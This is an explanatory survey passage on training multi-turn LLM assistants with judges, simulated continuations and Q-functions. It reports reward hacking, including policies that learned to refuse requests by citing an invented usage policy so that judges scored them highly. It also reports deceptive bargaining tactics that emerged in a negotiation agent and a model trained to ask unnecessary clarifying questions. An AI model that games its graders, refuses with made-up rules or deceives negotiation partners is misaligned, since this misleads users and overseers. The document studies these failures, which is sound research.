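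*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models as judges of conversations, including some of the strongest models available in May 2026. The researchers generated 652 pairs of conversations and planted a single flaw in one conversation of each pair. The judge had to choose the better conversation and name the turn and type of the flaw. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to rate judges and pairs on the same scale, so that a judge has a 50% chance of being right about a pair with the same rating as its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating of the judges, 1959, and gpt-oss-20b had the lowest, 762.

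The hardest flaw to identify was failing to ask for clarification, with a median rating of 1525. Based on these ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro would be right about a typical pair of this kind 92% of the time, and GPT-5.4 mini only 26% of the time. Weaker judges tended to mislabel the flaw as evasion. A developer training an assistant to ask clarifying questions may therefore find that a cheap judge is least reliable on that behaviour.

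Judges also did better on pairs they had written themselves. GPT-5.5 wrote the main set and ranked second on it. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order.

### Overfitting to a judge

A judge's scores can match human judgments before training but diverge from them during training, because the policy learns to produce whatever the judge scores too highly. Most measurements of this effect come from training on single replies.

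In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the next reply in counselling conversations, using a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but the score on a separate test of whole counselling conversations peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. In a similar experiment with short stories, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

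Another model reduced the problem by looking through samples of the replies every five steps and writing penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to score highly. With these penalties, the final score on the counselling test was 3.80. Training on several turns of conversation with a simulated user did not prevent the problem by itself, but the penalties helped there too.

Developers can also test the policy with judges not used in training. Suh and colleagues use two models as judges in training and three others in testing, and also run a study with people. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the scores of a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies on the small judges' scores. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the scores they gave the policies kept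 rising while the scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. However, a new judge may share the weaknesses of the judges used in training.

When the small judges did reason first, the policies also scored very well with gpt-oss-120b, but only because they had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented usage policy that forbade it, and then state that the refusal was appropriate. Someone reading a few of the outputs would have noticed the problem at once, but the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. On a creative writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred one such policy, based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

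### Scoring an unfinished conversation

Even a perfectly accurate conversation-level reward applies only to finished conversations. In the football example, each ending that can follow the clarifying question scores either 0.9 or −0.1, but the question's Q-value also depends on how likely each ending is.

A judge that rates an unfinished conversation directly has to predict what the user and the policy will write. It can do this badly even if its ratings of finished transcripts agree closely with people's.

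## How do sampled continuations estimate the value of a reply?

Developers can use forward sampling to estimate a reply's Q-value by simulating the conversation that follows, instead of asking a judge to predict how it will turn out. The policy and a user simulator continue the conversation from the reply several times. The developers then score each result, and the average score is their estimate.

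### An early version for negotiation

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) used the idea in a bargaining game. Two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and must agree by text message on who gets what. Each player has private values for the items, adding up to 10. If they fail to agree, both score 0. The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues between people and trained a small neural network to imitate them. The network learned to predict both sides' messages, so it could also simulate the other player.

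The network trained only by imitation compromised too easily. There are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one, so accepting was often the more probable message even when a counter-offer would have earned more. Lewis and colleagues therefore had the network draft 10 possible messages at each turn, simulate the rest of the dialogue five times after each, and send the message with the highest average score. These simulations, which they called dialogue rollouts, did not change the network itself. Separately, the researchers trained a version of the network by reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the original.

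| System | Score against the imitation network | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Rollouts added 1.9 points against the imitation network but only 0.5 against people. The system that used both methods scored highest against the network but slightly below plain imitation against people. It bargained hard and often repeated the same demand in new words. The simulated partner tended to give in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

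The system also annoyed people by opening with "I agree" and then making a different offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest it did this because, in the dialogues it learned from, messages that began with that phrase usually came at the end, and the other player rarely kept bargaining. In the rollouts, the phrase therefore seemed to get offers accepted.

Some of the tactics were deceptive, although nobody had programmed them. In one dialogue, only the two hats were worth points to the system. It first asked for everything except the ball, then conceded the books, which were worth nothing to it, and got the hats for a full 10 points.

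### The procedure

Lewis and colleagues used the averages to choose messages during a conversation. Developers of language models more often use them as training scores, so that the trained model can reply well without simulating anything. At one point in a conversation, the procedure is:

1. Take a transcript that ends with a user's message, and give the simulator a hidden goal.
2. Draw several candidate replies from the policy.
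3. Add one candidate to the transcript. The simulator writes the user's next message, the policy replies, and they continue for up to $w$ further turns or until the simulator ends the conversation. The limit $w$ is the window.
4. Score the whole conversation with the conversation-level reward.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the candidate has $n$ scores, then average them.
6. Do the same for the other candidates.

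If $C_1, \dots, C_n$ are the conversations that follow reply $a$ in state $s$, the estimate is

$$\hat{Q}_w(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(C_i).$$

With eight candidates, three continuations each and a window of two turns, scoring the replies at a single point takes 48 further turns. The simulator and the policy each write one message per turn, for a total of 96 extra messages. The developer also needs 24 conversation scores, each of which may require a call to an LLM judge.

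### How accurate is the average?

Suppose the scores of a reply's continuations have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average of $n$ of them then has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many continuations. If a conversation is equally likely to succeed or fail, and success scores 1 and failure 0, $\sigma$ is 0.5. The standard error is then 0.29 with three continuations and 0.14 with twelve.

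This makes small differences expensive to detect. Suppose one reply leads to success 60% of the time and another 50%. The difference between their two averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The standard error of the difference must be 0.05 for the true difference of 0.10 to be two standard errors, which requires 196 continuations per reply. With eight candidates and a window of two, that would be 6,272 messages.

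Larger differences need fewer samples. In the football example, asking is worth 0.72 and guessing 0.5, and 33 continuations per reply are enough to separate them by two standard errors. With one continuation each, guessing gets the higher score 59% of the time, as calculated earlier. With three it does so 33% of the time, and with nine, 10%. (This assumes that the simulator draws a new goal for each continuation.)

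Developers can train on uncertain comparisons between replies because training combines the results from thousands of points in different conversations. Scores that favour the better reply two times out of three still improve the policy on average. Gao and colleagues even train on the difference in score between two continuations from the same point, a method covered in a later section.

Sampling more continuations does not remove an error they all share. If the simulator behaves differently from real users, the average will approach the wrong value, as it did in the bargaining game. A short window has the same effect.

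Suppose a user is equally likely to want any of four things, and the assistant needs two questions to find out which. Each question lowers the reward by 0.1, and after both the assistant always answers correctly. The Q-value of the first question is 0.8, compared with 0.25 for guessing at once. With a window of one, the simulated user answers the first question, the assistant asks the second, and the continuation stops before the assistant gives its final answer, so it scores −0.2. Averaging a thousand such continuations would still give −0.2, and the policy would learn to guess. A window of two includes the final answer, so the estimate is 0.8.

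A short window can distort the ranking of candidates because it undervalues replies whose benefits come later, such as questions. If it lowered every candidate's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same.

A longer window costs more, and the extra messages can also add random variation that has nothing to do with the reply being scored. The average squared error of the estimate is

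$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Suppose a window causes a bias of 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.5. With three continuations, the random error is 0.29, nearly three times the bias, so a developer with spare computing power should first sample more continuations. With 100, the random error is only 0.05, and extending the window would help more.

### Looking one turn ahead

Zhang and colleagues, whose results for clarifying questions appeared earlier, use a window of one turn. Their datasets list the different answers that people accepted for each query, so they can create one simulated user per answer. A question's score is the share of these users who get their answer:

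$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

where $k$ is the number of users, $y_i$ is the answer that user $i$ wants and $\hat{y}_i$ is the one the assistant gives. Because the sum includes every listed goal once, drawing an unrepresentative set of goals cannot distort it. It also gives each listed answer equal weight, however many real users want it.

A direct answer gets its score the same way. In the football example, giving the date for soccer satisfies one of the two users and scores 0.5, while a question that lets the assistant satisfy both users scores 1. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins because it saves a turn.

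Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring each question by the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, rather than by whether the final answer was right. This score can distinguish between two questions even when neither leads to a correct answer, but it worked less well. On Llama 2, the resulting model had an answer F1 of 27.2, compared with 32.8 for the simpler score. The gap was 2.4 points on Gemma and 0.6 on Llama 3.

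Asking a clarifying question helped even on queries that the dataset labels unambiguous. With Llama 2, F1 on these queries was 25.4 when the model answered directly and 38.3 when it asked first. This gain may be partly an artefact of the simulation. The simulated user knows the right answer, which a real person asking a factual question usually doesn't, and the researchers rejected its responses only if they contained that answer, so it could still give hints.

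### CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues use a longer window and apply forward sampling to open-ended tasks. They call their method CollabLLM and the quantity it estimates the Multiturn-aware Reward. For a reply $a$ to a user with goal $g$, it is

$$\mathrm{MR}(a \mid s, g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(C \mid g) \mid s, a\,\right],$$

where $C$ is the whole conversation, including its unknown future. This is the Q-value for one particular user. Wu and colleagues estimate it from three continuations with a window of two, and $R$ is the composite reward described in the previous section.

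GPT-4o-mini plays the user. For a writing task, its prompt includes the article the user supposedly wants. The prompt also contains instructions to make vague requests at first, put in little effort, sometimes make mistakes such as misspelling "climate change", and end the chat once the user is satisfied or the assistant cannot help further.

The researchers first built 500 training conversations for each of three tasks (writing documents, programming and mathematics). At each turn, GPT-4o wrote several candidate replies, the researchers ranked them using forward sampling, and the conversation continued from the best one. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on these conversations, either to imitate the best replies (supervised fine-tuning) or with DPO on pairs of better and worse replies. In a second stage, Llama wrote its own replies and continuations, and the researchers trained it further with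 PPO or DPO.

The first stage estimates values as if GPT-4o will write the assistant's later replies, so the estimates can be too high for questions whose answers Llama would use badly. The second stage avoids this by using on-policy data.

The mathematics conversations contain only 2,527 turns, but forward sampling with just two candidates per turn would generate up to about 60,000 messages.

The preferred replies in the mathematics set had an average estimated value of 0.86, compared with 0.55 for the rejected ones. This gap of 0.32 is weak evidence that the preferred replies were really better, because choosing the higher of two noisy estimates creates a gap even when the replies are equally good. For example, if both replies led to success half the time, their estimates from three continuations each would differ by 0.31 on average.

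Testing the trained models in new conversations with the simulator gives better evidence. The "prompted" version below is the original Llama model with instructions to ask questions and take the initiative.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Documents (BLEU) | Code that passes its tests | Correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
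| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| First-stage DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
| Second-stage PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Second-stage DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report that second-stage DPO gives an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the prompted version. The absolute gains are 1.8 BLEU points, 2 percentage points in programming and 4 in mathematics. On 200 mathematics problems, 4 points means solving 33 instead of 25. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it could easily be chance. All four trained versions beat the prompted one on all three tasks, which is more convincing, although the four share much of their training data.

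The trained models also wrote less. Second-stage DPO cut the average mathematics conversation from 3,400 tokens to 2,370. On the document task, an LLM judge's rating of the assistant's interactivity rose from 46 to 92 out of 100, but a large increase was to be expected because the training reward included a similar rating.

Wu and colleagues also compared windows of zero to three turns on the document task. With a window of zero, the composite reward applies only to the conversation up to the reply. That version did worse than those with longer windows, as did versions trained on a judge's rating of helpfulness or on BLEU alone. Results generally improved as the window grew, and they chose two turns as a compromise between performance and cost.

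One example shows where the benefit comes from. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately gives code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user did not request. Another reply asks which splitting method the user wants and how to handle errors. The helpfulness judge rated the code higher. Both replies scored 0 on the task alone, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With a window of two or three, the question scored much higher, because the later conversation produced a function that passed every test.

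Other developers can now run the procedure with standard training software. nano-verl's *Recipe*, a guide for one such library, includes settings for the number of continuations, the maximum number of further turns and the weight of each part of the reward.

#### Tests with people

Wu and colleagues also asked 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. Each conversation lasted at least eight turns. Of the CollabLLM users, 56.9% rated the finished document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. On average, CollabLLM users also took 10.4% less time than users of the original model and 15.6% less than users of the prompted one.

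The paper's abstract reports a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. That number matches the gap between 56.9% and 39.3%, which are shares of top ratings, not average ratings. In an article for Microsoft Research, Wu and colleagues compare CollabLLM with the better of the two other assistants on each measure. CollabLLM's average document rating was 0.12 points higher on the ten-point scale, its interaction rating was 0.14 points higher, and it saved users 129 seconds. The time saving is therefore clearer than the improvement in ratings.

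Participants liked that CollabLLM's questions made them think of things they had overlooked. But one complained that it asked for information they had already given.

#### The cost of asking more

The training also made the model ask unnecessary questions. Wu and colleagues took the version trained on programming and tested it on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short texts. Some of the questions are ambiguous, such as "Where did they go when they left?" after a story in which people leave two different places. The model should ask for clarification if the question is ambiguous and answer it otherwise.

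| Model | Right action, ambiguous questions | Right action, unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |

CollabLLM has the highest average across the two columns, 62.6%, compared with 53.3% for the original model. This average counts the two columns equally, as if half of all questions were ambiguous. CollabLLM scores 36.6 points higher than the original model on ambiguous questions and 18.1 points lower on the others, so it makes more correct decisions overall only if more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous.

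The simulator's instructions may explain part of this. In training, the simulated users tended to start with vague requests, so asking was often worthwhile. Estimates based on such users will overstate the value of asking for people who state clearly what they want. Sampling more continuations would not correct this, because they would all involve the same kind of user.

### Preparing the continuations in advance

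CollabLLM's second stage has to call the simulator throughout training. Two methods from 2026 change how the continuations work. The first, DialogGRPO, runs all the simulations before training starts (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, 2026).

They start with real requests to a commercial AI assistant and list the pieces of information in each one, such as the task, the budget or the location. They then hide some of these pieces and build a graph of the ways an assistant could recover them. Each state in the graph is the set of pieces the assistant has so far. From each state, GLM-5.1, a strong model that is given the missing pieces, proposes several questions. A simulated user answers them, and each useful answer leads to a new state.

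An assistant that asks about the budget and then the location ends up in the same state as one that asks in the opposite order. The values computed for that state therefore apply to both conversations, which would be impossible if the state were the full transcript. The drawback is that the graph represents only the facts revealed, so two conversations with the same facts count as the same even if one of them irritated the user.

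To score a question, the method samples several paths from the state it leads to through to the end of the graph. Each path's score is how well its final answer covers the needed information, minus a penalty for each turn. The average score is the question's lookahead value, and the question also gets a bonus for the information it reveals immediately. The model being trained then learns to reproduce the proposed questions, with exponentially more weight on those that score above the others in the same state.

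The questions in these paths come from GLM-5.1 rather than the policy, so the lookahead value is not quite the Q-value defined earlier. It depends on follow-up questions that the policy may not be able to ask.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B and tested it on complete requests and on very vague versions of them. For example, someone who wants a private room for a business dinner might write only "Palo Alto Japanese food". Coverage measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the final answer matches the information in the complete request.

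| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asks when the request is very vague | Asks when the request is complete | Coverage, very vague requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.38 |
| Prompted to ask | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.50 |
| Imitating the best paths | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.63 |
| DialogGRPO | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.67 |

Unlike the prompted version, the trained models rarely asked questions when a request was already complete. Most of the gain came from imitating the best paths in the graph. Without the lookahead value, DialogGRPO's coverage fell from 0.67 to 0.60, below that of imitation alone, so rewarding immediate information was not enough.

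Zhang, Bao and colleagues also compared their method, DialogGRPO, with CollabLLM on a version of Llama 3.1 8B. CollabLLM asked questions about only 4.4% of the very vague requests and had a coverage of 0.37, while DialogGRPO asked questions about 82.0% and had a coverage of 0.49. But CollabLLM was trained on documents, code and mathematics, while DialogGRPO was trained on the same kind of request as the test. The result is therefore better evidence that the habit of asking transfers poorly between tasks than that either method estimates values better. The simulated user also gives the missing information whenever a question matches it. The researchers acknowledge that real people may answer partially or refuse, so the reported gains are probably an upper bound.

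### Restoring the user's state

The second method still runs simulations during training, but its simulator keeps track of the user's state of mind. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train assistants for emotional support. The simulator records how negative and how agitated the user feels, along with a written summary of how the user understands the problem and plans to deal with it.

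To compare four replies at the same point, the simulator returns to the saved state before continuing from each one, so the same user receives each reply in the same mood. A simulator that has only the transcript might portray the user as calm in one continuation and upset in another, which would add noise to the comparison.

The reward is the change in the user's state rather than a score for the finished conversation. If $r_t$ is the state's score now and $r_{t+h}$ is its score $h$ turns later, the reply's reward is $r_{t+h} - r_t$. The simulator produces two such scores, one for emotional relief and one for progress in thinking about the problem. Their weights depend on the user's mood, and emotional relief is weighted more heavily when the user is very agitated. If one score rises and the other falls, they have equal weight.

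Bo and colleagues tried horizons of one, two and three turns, and two worked best. They attribute the worse result at three turns to noise from later replies.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.9 |
| After supervised warm-up | 73.5 |
| Full training, looking at the next turn only | 75.4 |
| Full training, looking two turns ahead | 79.1 |

Of the 20.2 points gained, 14.6 came from the warm-up, in which the model imitated replies that another model had improved with access to the user's hidden needs. Looking two turns ahead instead of one added 3.7 points. This is probably not due to chance, since repeating the full training with three random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.8.

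The researchers also found that scoring each reply from its own continuations worked better than giving every reply the final score of its whole conversation, when both methods used the same number of simulated turns. But reinforcement learning improved less on the warm-up when the simulated users' needs changed in different ways from those in training. On these users, the full method scored 73.4 and the warm-up alone 71.6, a gain of 1.7 points instead of 5.6.

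## Can a model learn to predict the outcome without simulating it?

A neural network can learn to estimate Q-values from finished conversations. It takes the transcript so far and a candidate reply as input, and outputs the predicted reward. Once trained, it scores a reply in a single pass, without simulating a user or generating further messages. Researchers call this network a Q-function, or a critic when it guides the training of a policy.

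Forward sampling averages the outcomes of several continuations of the same reply. Logs of real conversations contain only one continuation of each reply, so a Q-function has to average over similar replies in similar conversations. If 500 customers asked a shop about delivery, the assistant gave each a date, and 300 of them then bought something, the Q-function can learn to predict about 0.6 for that reply in similar conversations.

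### Two ways to label a turn

To train the network, developers cut each logged conversation into one example per turn and give each example a target number. In Monte Carlo regression, the target is the reward that actually followed. If $r_t$ is the reward after the reply in turn $t$, $T$ is the last turn and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the label is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T.$$

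Training adjusts the Q-function $\hat{Q}$ to minimize the squared differences $(\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t) - G_t)^2$. A single outcome $G_t$ is a noisy estimate of the average, but the prediction with the smallest squared error over many similar examples is the average of their outcomes.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses only the reward from the current turn and lets the network's own estimate for the next turn stand in for everything later:

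$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, \hat{Q}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}).$$

Suppose a bicycle shop's assistant asks what the customer needs, recommends a bicycle and gives a delivery date, and the customer then agrees to buy. The rewards for the three replies are 0, 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The untrained network's estimates are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60.

| Reply | Monte Carlo label | First TD label | Second TD label | Third TD label |
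|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the customer needs | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Recommends a model | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gives a delivery date | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first TD label for the opening question is 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36, which doesn't depend on the sale. If each pass through the data moves the estimates all the way to their labels, the effect of the sale moves back one turn per pass and reaches the opening question on the third. If the customer had left without buying, all three Monte Carlo labels would be 0, but the first two replies would still start with TD labels of 0.36 and 0.54.

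Monte Carlo labels therefore vary more than TD labels, though they are right on average. If half of such conversations end in a sale at the third turn, the label for the opening question is either 0.81 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. TD labels vary less because they depend only on the next turn, but they are biased whenever the network's estimate for that turn is wrong.

TD learning helps most when different conversations reach the same point. Suppose an unusual opening appears only once in the logs, and the customer then asked about delivery and didn't buy. In other conversations, 60% of customers who reached that point did buy. The Monte Carlo label for the opening is 0, and the TD label is about 0.54. The TD label is better if the opening had no lasting effect. If it irritated customers in a way the network fails to detect, the Monte Carlo labels would eventually reveal the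 damage, but the TD labels might not.

Monte Carlo labels also stay fixed during training, so fitting them is ordinary supervised learning. TD labels change whenever the network is updated, and an error in the value estimate for one turn can spread to the estimates for others.

TD learning can make better use of old conversations than Monte Carlo learning. A Monte Carlo label reflects all the later replies in the log, so if an older policy wrote them, the label estimates the older policy's Q-value. A TD label needs only the user's next message from the log, because the current policy can write the reply to it and the network can score that reply.

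### ArCHer: critics trained with TD learning

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) uses TD learning to train a language model at two levels. At the upper level, critics estimate the value of whole replies. At the lower level, the policy writes a reply token by token and, at the end, receives the reply's estimated advantage as its reward. The lower level works like ordinary training on single replies, except that the critics replace the reward model.

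One critic estimates the Q-value and the other the state value. Their targets are

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \bar{V}(s'), \qquad \hat{V}(s) \leftarrow \text{average of } \bar{Q}(s,a) \text{ over replies } a \text{ from the current policy},$$

where $s'$ is the state after the user's next message. The bars mark copies of the critics that change more slowly, which keeps the labels steadier. Zhou and colleagues also train two versions of each critic and use the lower estimates, because critics tend to overestimate.

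When a whole reply counts as one action, information about the outcome has to pass through fewer steps. Three replies of 64 tokens each make three steps at the upper level, but 192 if every token counts as an action. Zhou and colleagues prove that the worst-case bound on the error in estimated advantages is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times larger for a token-level critic than for a reply-level one, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a reply. With $L = 64$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the bound is 7.6 times larger.

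The researchers tested ArCHer on games such as Twenty Questions, in which the policy tries to identify one of 157 words and loses a point for each question. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. Much of the difference comes from ArCHer's reuse of old conversations, which PPO discards after each update. In another game, training became unstable when the researchers kept only the latest 48 conversations.

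Most of these experiments used GPT-2, which has about 100 million parameters, although a 7-billion-parameter model also learned to play a simplified Twenty Questions. ArCHer still needs thousands of interactions, and Zhou and colleagues note that a study with live users might provide only about 100.

### Learning from a deployed assistant's logs

The sales assistant at Meta described earlier has plenty of users, but they are slow to respond. A training program that needed a customer's answer before every update would spend most of its time waiting. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, a paper they revised in 2026, therefore train in rounds:

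1. Release the current policy to some customers for days or weeks, and log the conversations and their outcomes.
2. Give each reply a Monte Carlo label and fit a Q-function to the labels.
3. Train the policy with ordinary single-reply GRPO, using the Q-function as the reward model.
4. Release the new policy, check whether purchases or other outcomes improve, and start again.

In the third step, the policy generates several new replies to a logged transcript, and the Q-function scores each one without a customer or simulator having to answer. Unlike a standard reward model, the Q-function predicts how the conversation will turn out.

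The researchers chose Monte Carlo labels because every round starts with on-policy data, which removes the main reason to use TD learning. They consider TD learning compute-intensive and potentially unstable for language models, but acknowledge that Monte Carlo estimates could be less accurate when conversations are very long or unpredictable.

#### What the theory guarantees

An earlier section explained why improving one reply at a time improves the whole conversation if the Q-values are exact. The revised paper proves this with a formula called the performance difference lemma. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

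$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) = V^{\pi}(s_0) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the average is over conversations in which the new policy writes every reply. If its replies have an average advantage of at least zero in every state, the added term cannot be negative.

With an imperfect Q-function, the guarantee needs a margin for error. Suppose training maximises the predicted Q-value minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. Let $\epsilon_Q$ be the Q-function's largest error, and let $\delta_s$ be the optimisation slack, meaning how far the new policy falls short of the best possible result of this training in state $s$. The new policy is at least as good as the old one if, on average over the states it reaches,

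$$\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) \;\ge\; \delta_s + 2\epsilon_Q.$$

The penalty counts as a gain because staying with the old policy would have incurred no penalty. If training has moved away from that policy, the predicted improvement must therefore be at least as large as the penalty, apart from the slack. The Q error counts twice because the Q-function might overrate the new replies and underrate the old ones.

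For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the KL divergence is 1.5 and the slack is 0.02. The left side is then 0.15. If the Q error is at most 0.05, the right side is 0.12 and the condition holds. If the error can reach 0.07, the right side is 0.16 and the guarantee no longer applies, although the policy may still have improved.

The order of the two policies matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. The appendix of the 2025 version switched between the two orders. The proof requires $\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the new policy's replies, and the revised version uses it throughout.

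However, the experiments set $\beta$ to 0, so the condition would hold only if both the Q-function and the optimisation were perfect. With $\beta$ at 0, the theorem only limits the possible loss to the average of $\delta_s + 2\epsilon_Q$ divided by $1-\gamma$, because the weights $\gamma^t$ in the lemma add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a $\gamma$ of 0.9, a Q error of 0.05 and no slack, the limit is 1, the full value of a sale, so experiments are needed to show whether the method works in practice.

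#### Results in six negotiation games

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, had no experiments. A later version, *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF* (2026), renamed the method Iterative GRPO and tested it on simulated sales conversations. The latest version calls it IterPO and uses six negotiation games, including the bargaining game over books, hats and balls from the previous section.

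Qwen 2.5 7B plays both sides of each conversation, but training updates only the side that talks to the customer. The other side stands in for real customers and helps produce the logs. Each of the four rounds uses 400 conversations, with each of 100 scenarios played four times. The Q-function is a frozen copy of the language model with a small trainable network on top.

The scores below are average discounted rewards over 100 new scenarios per game. "Next reward only" is the same method with $\gamma$ set to 0, so nothing after the other side's next message counts. KTO raises the probability of replies from conversations that ended in a deal and lowers the probability of the others. The games have different scales, so scores are comparable only within a row.

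| Game | Original model | KTO | ArCHer | Next reward only | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item (Craigslist) | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money (Ultimatum) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Books, hats and balls (Deal or No Deal) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Camping supplies (CaSiNo) | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer (Job Interview) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
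| Project terms (Alliance) | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

IterPO scored highest in five of the six games. The last two columns show how much it gained from looking further ahead. The gain was 0.10 for project terms and 0.12 for books, hats and balls, but only 0.01 for selling an item. Negotiating a single price may require little planning.

The comparison with ArCHer doesn't show whether Monte Carlo or TD labels are better, because the methods also update the policy differently. ArCHer's critics also used a smaller language model. When the researchers gave them the same kind of network as IterPO's Q-function, ArCHer did worse in all six games.

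More rounds did not always help. The table uses each method's best round, chosen by its scores in the training scenarios. In the game about project terms, IterPO's score in new scenarios fell from 0.65 in the best round to 0.51 in the last, close to the original model's 0.48. Its score in the training scenarios fell only from 0.71 to 0.66, so a developer watching only that score would have missed most of the decline.

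With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, IterPO was best or tied for best in four games. In the camping game it scored 0.06, compared with 0.23 for KTO. The original Llama scored 0.02 there, so nearly all the Monte Carlo labels would have been zero, which gives a Q-function little to learn from. Jiang and colleagues suggest using better prompts or some imitation training first if a model almost never reaches a deal.

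The trained Qwen policies reached deals sooner and got better terms. When selling an item, the policy offered to split the difference in 8.7% of conversations, down from 31.0%. In the job game, the recruiter revealed its private priorities less often (10.7%, down from 24.7%) and more often made concessions on issues that mattered to the candidate (79.7%, up from 52.0%). In one scenario with books, hats and balls, the original model kept repeating score calculations and never closed a deal. After training, it asked what the other side wanted and proposed a split worth 8 points to each, which the other side accepted at once.

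Nobody programmed these tactics. But the policy was trained and tested against the same frozen model, and people may respond differently, as they did in the earlier bargaining experiment.

### Replies that are rare in the logs

A Q-function can be accurate for the replies a policy usually writes and badly wrong for others. In the football example, asking is worth 0.72 and guessing 0.5. If the policy asks 10% of the time, 400 logged conversations contain about 40 questions, and their average reward has a standard error of 0.06. At 1%, there are about four questions and the standard error is 0.19, almost as large as the 0.22 difference between asking and guessing. At 0.1%, there is a two-in-three chance that the logs contain no questions. The network will still output a value for asking, based on other replies it treats as similar.

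Training then tends to favour the replies that the Q-function overrates. If eight replies are equally good and the prediction errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the Q-function will overrate the reply it scores highest by an average of 0.28. GRPO makes such replies more common, which can move the policy towards replies for which the Q-function is least reliable.

Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training on a fixed set of Twenty Questions games, with no new conversations. The worst possible score is −20.

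| Training on fixed data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitate all the games | −16.8 |
| Imitate the best games | −15.4 |
| Maximise the critics' estimated advantage | −20.0 |
| Maximise it and also imitate the games | −15.3 |
| Imitate the games, with more weight on replies with a high estimated advantage | −14.1 |

Maximising the estimates directly ruined the policy. The best method used the same kind of critics but trained only on replies in the data. This is safer, but the policy can't find a reply better than any in the data.

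Fresh data can correct overestimates. If the Q-function overrates a reply, the new policy uses it often. The next batch of logs then records the actual outcomes, and the next Q-function is more accurate. This is why Jiang and colleagues collect new data from users after each improvement instead of optimising repeatedly against the same Q-function.

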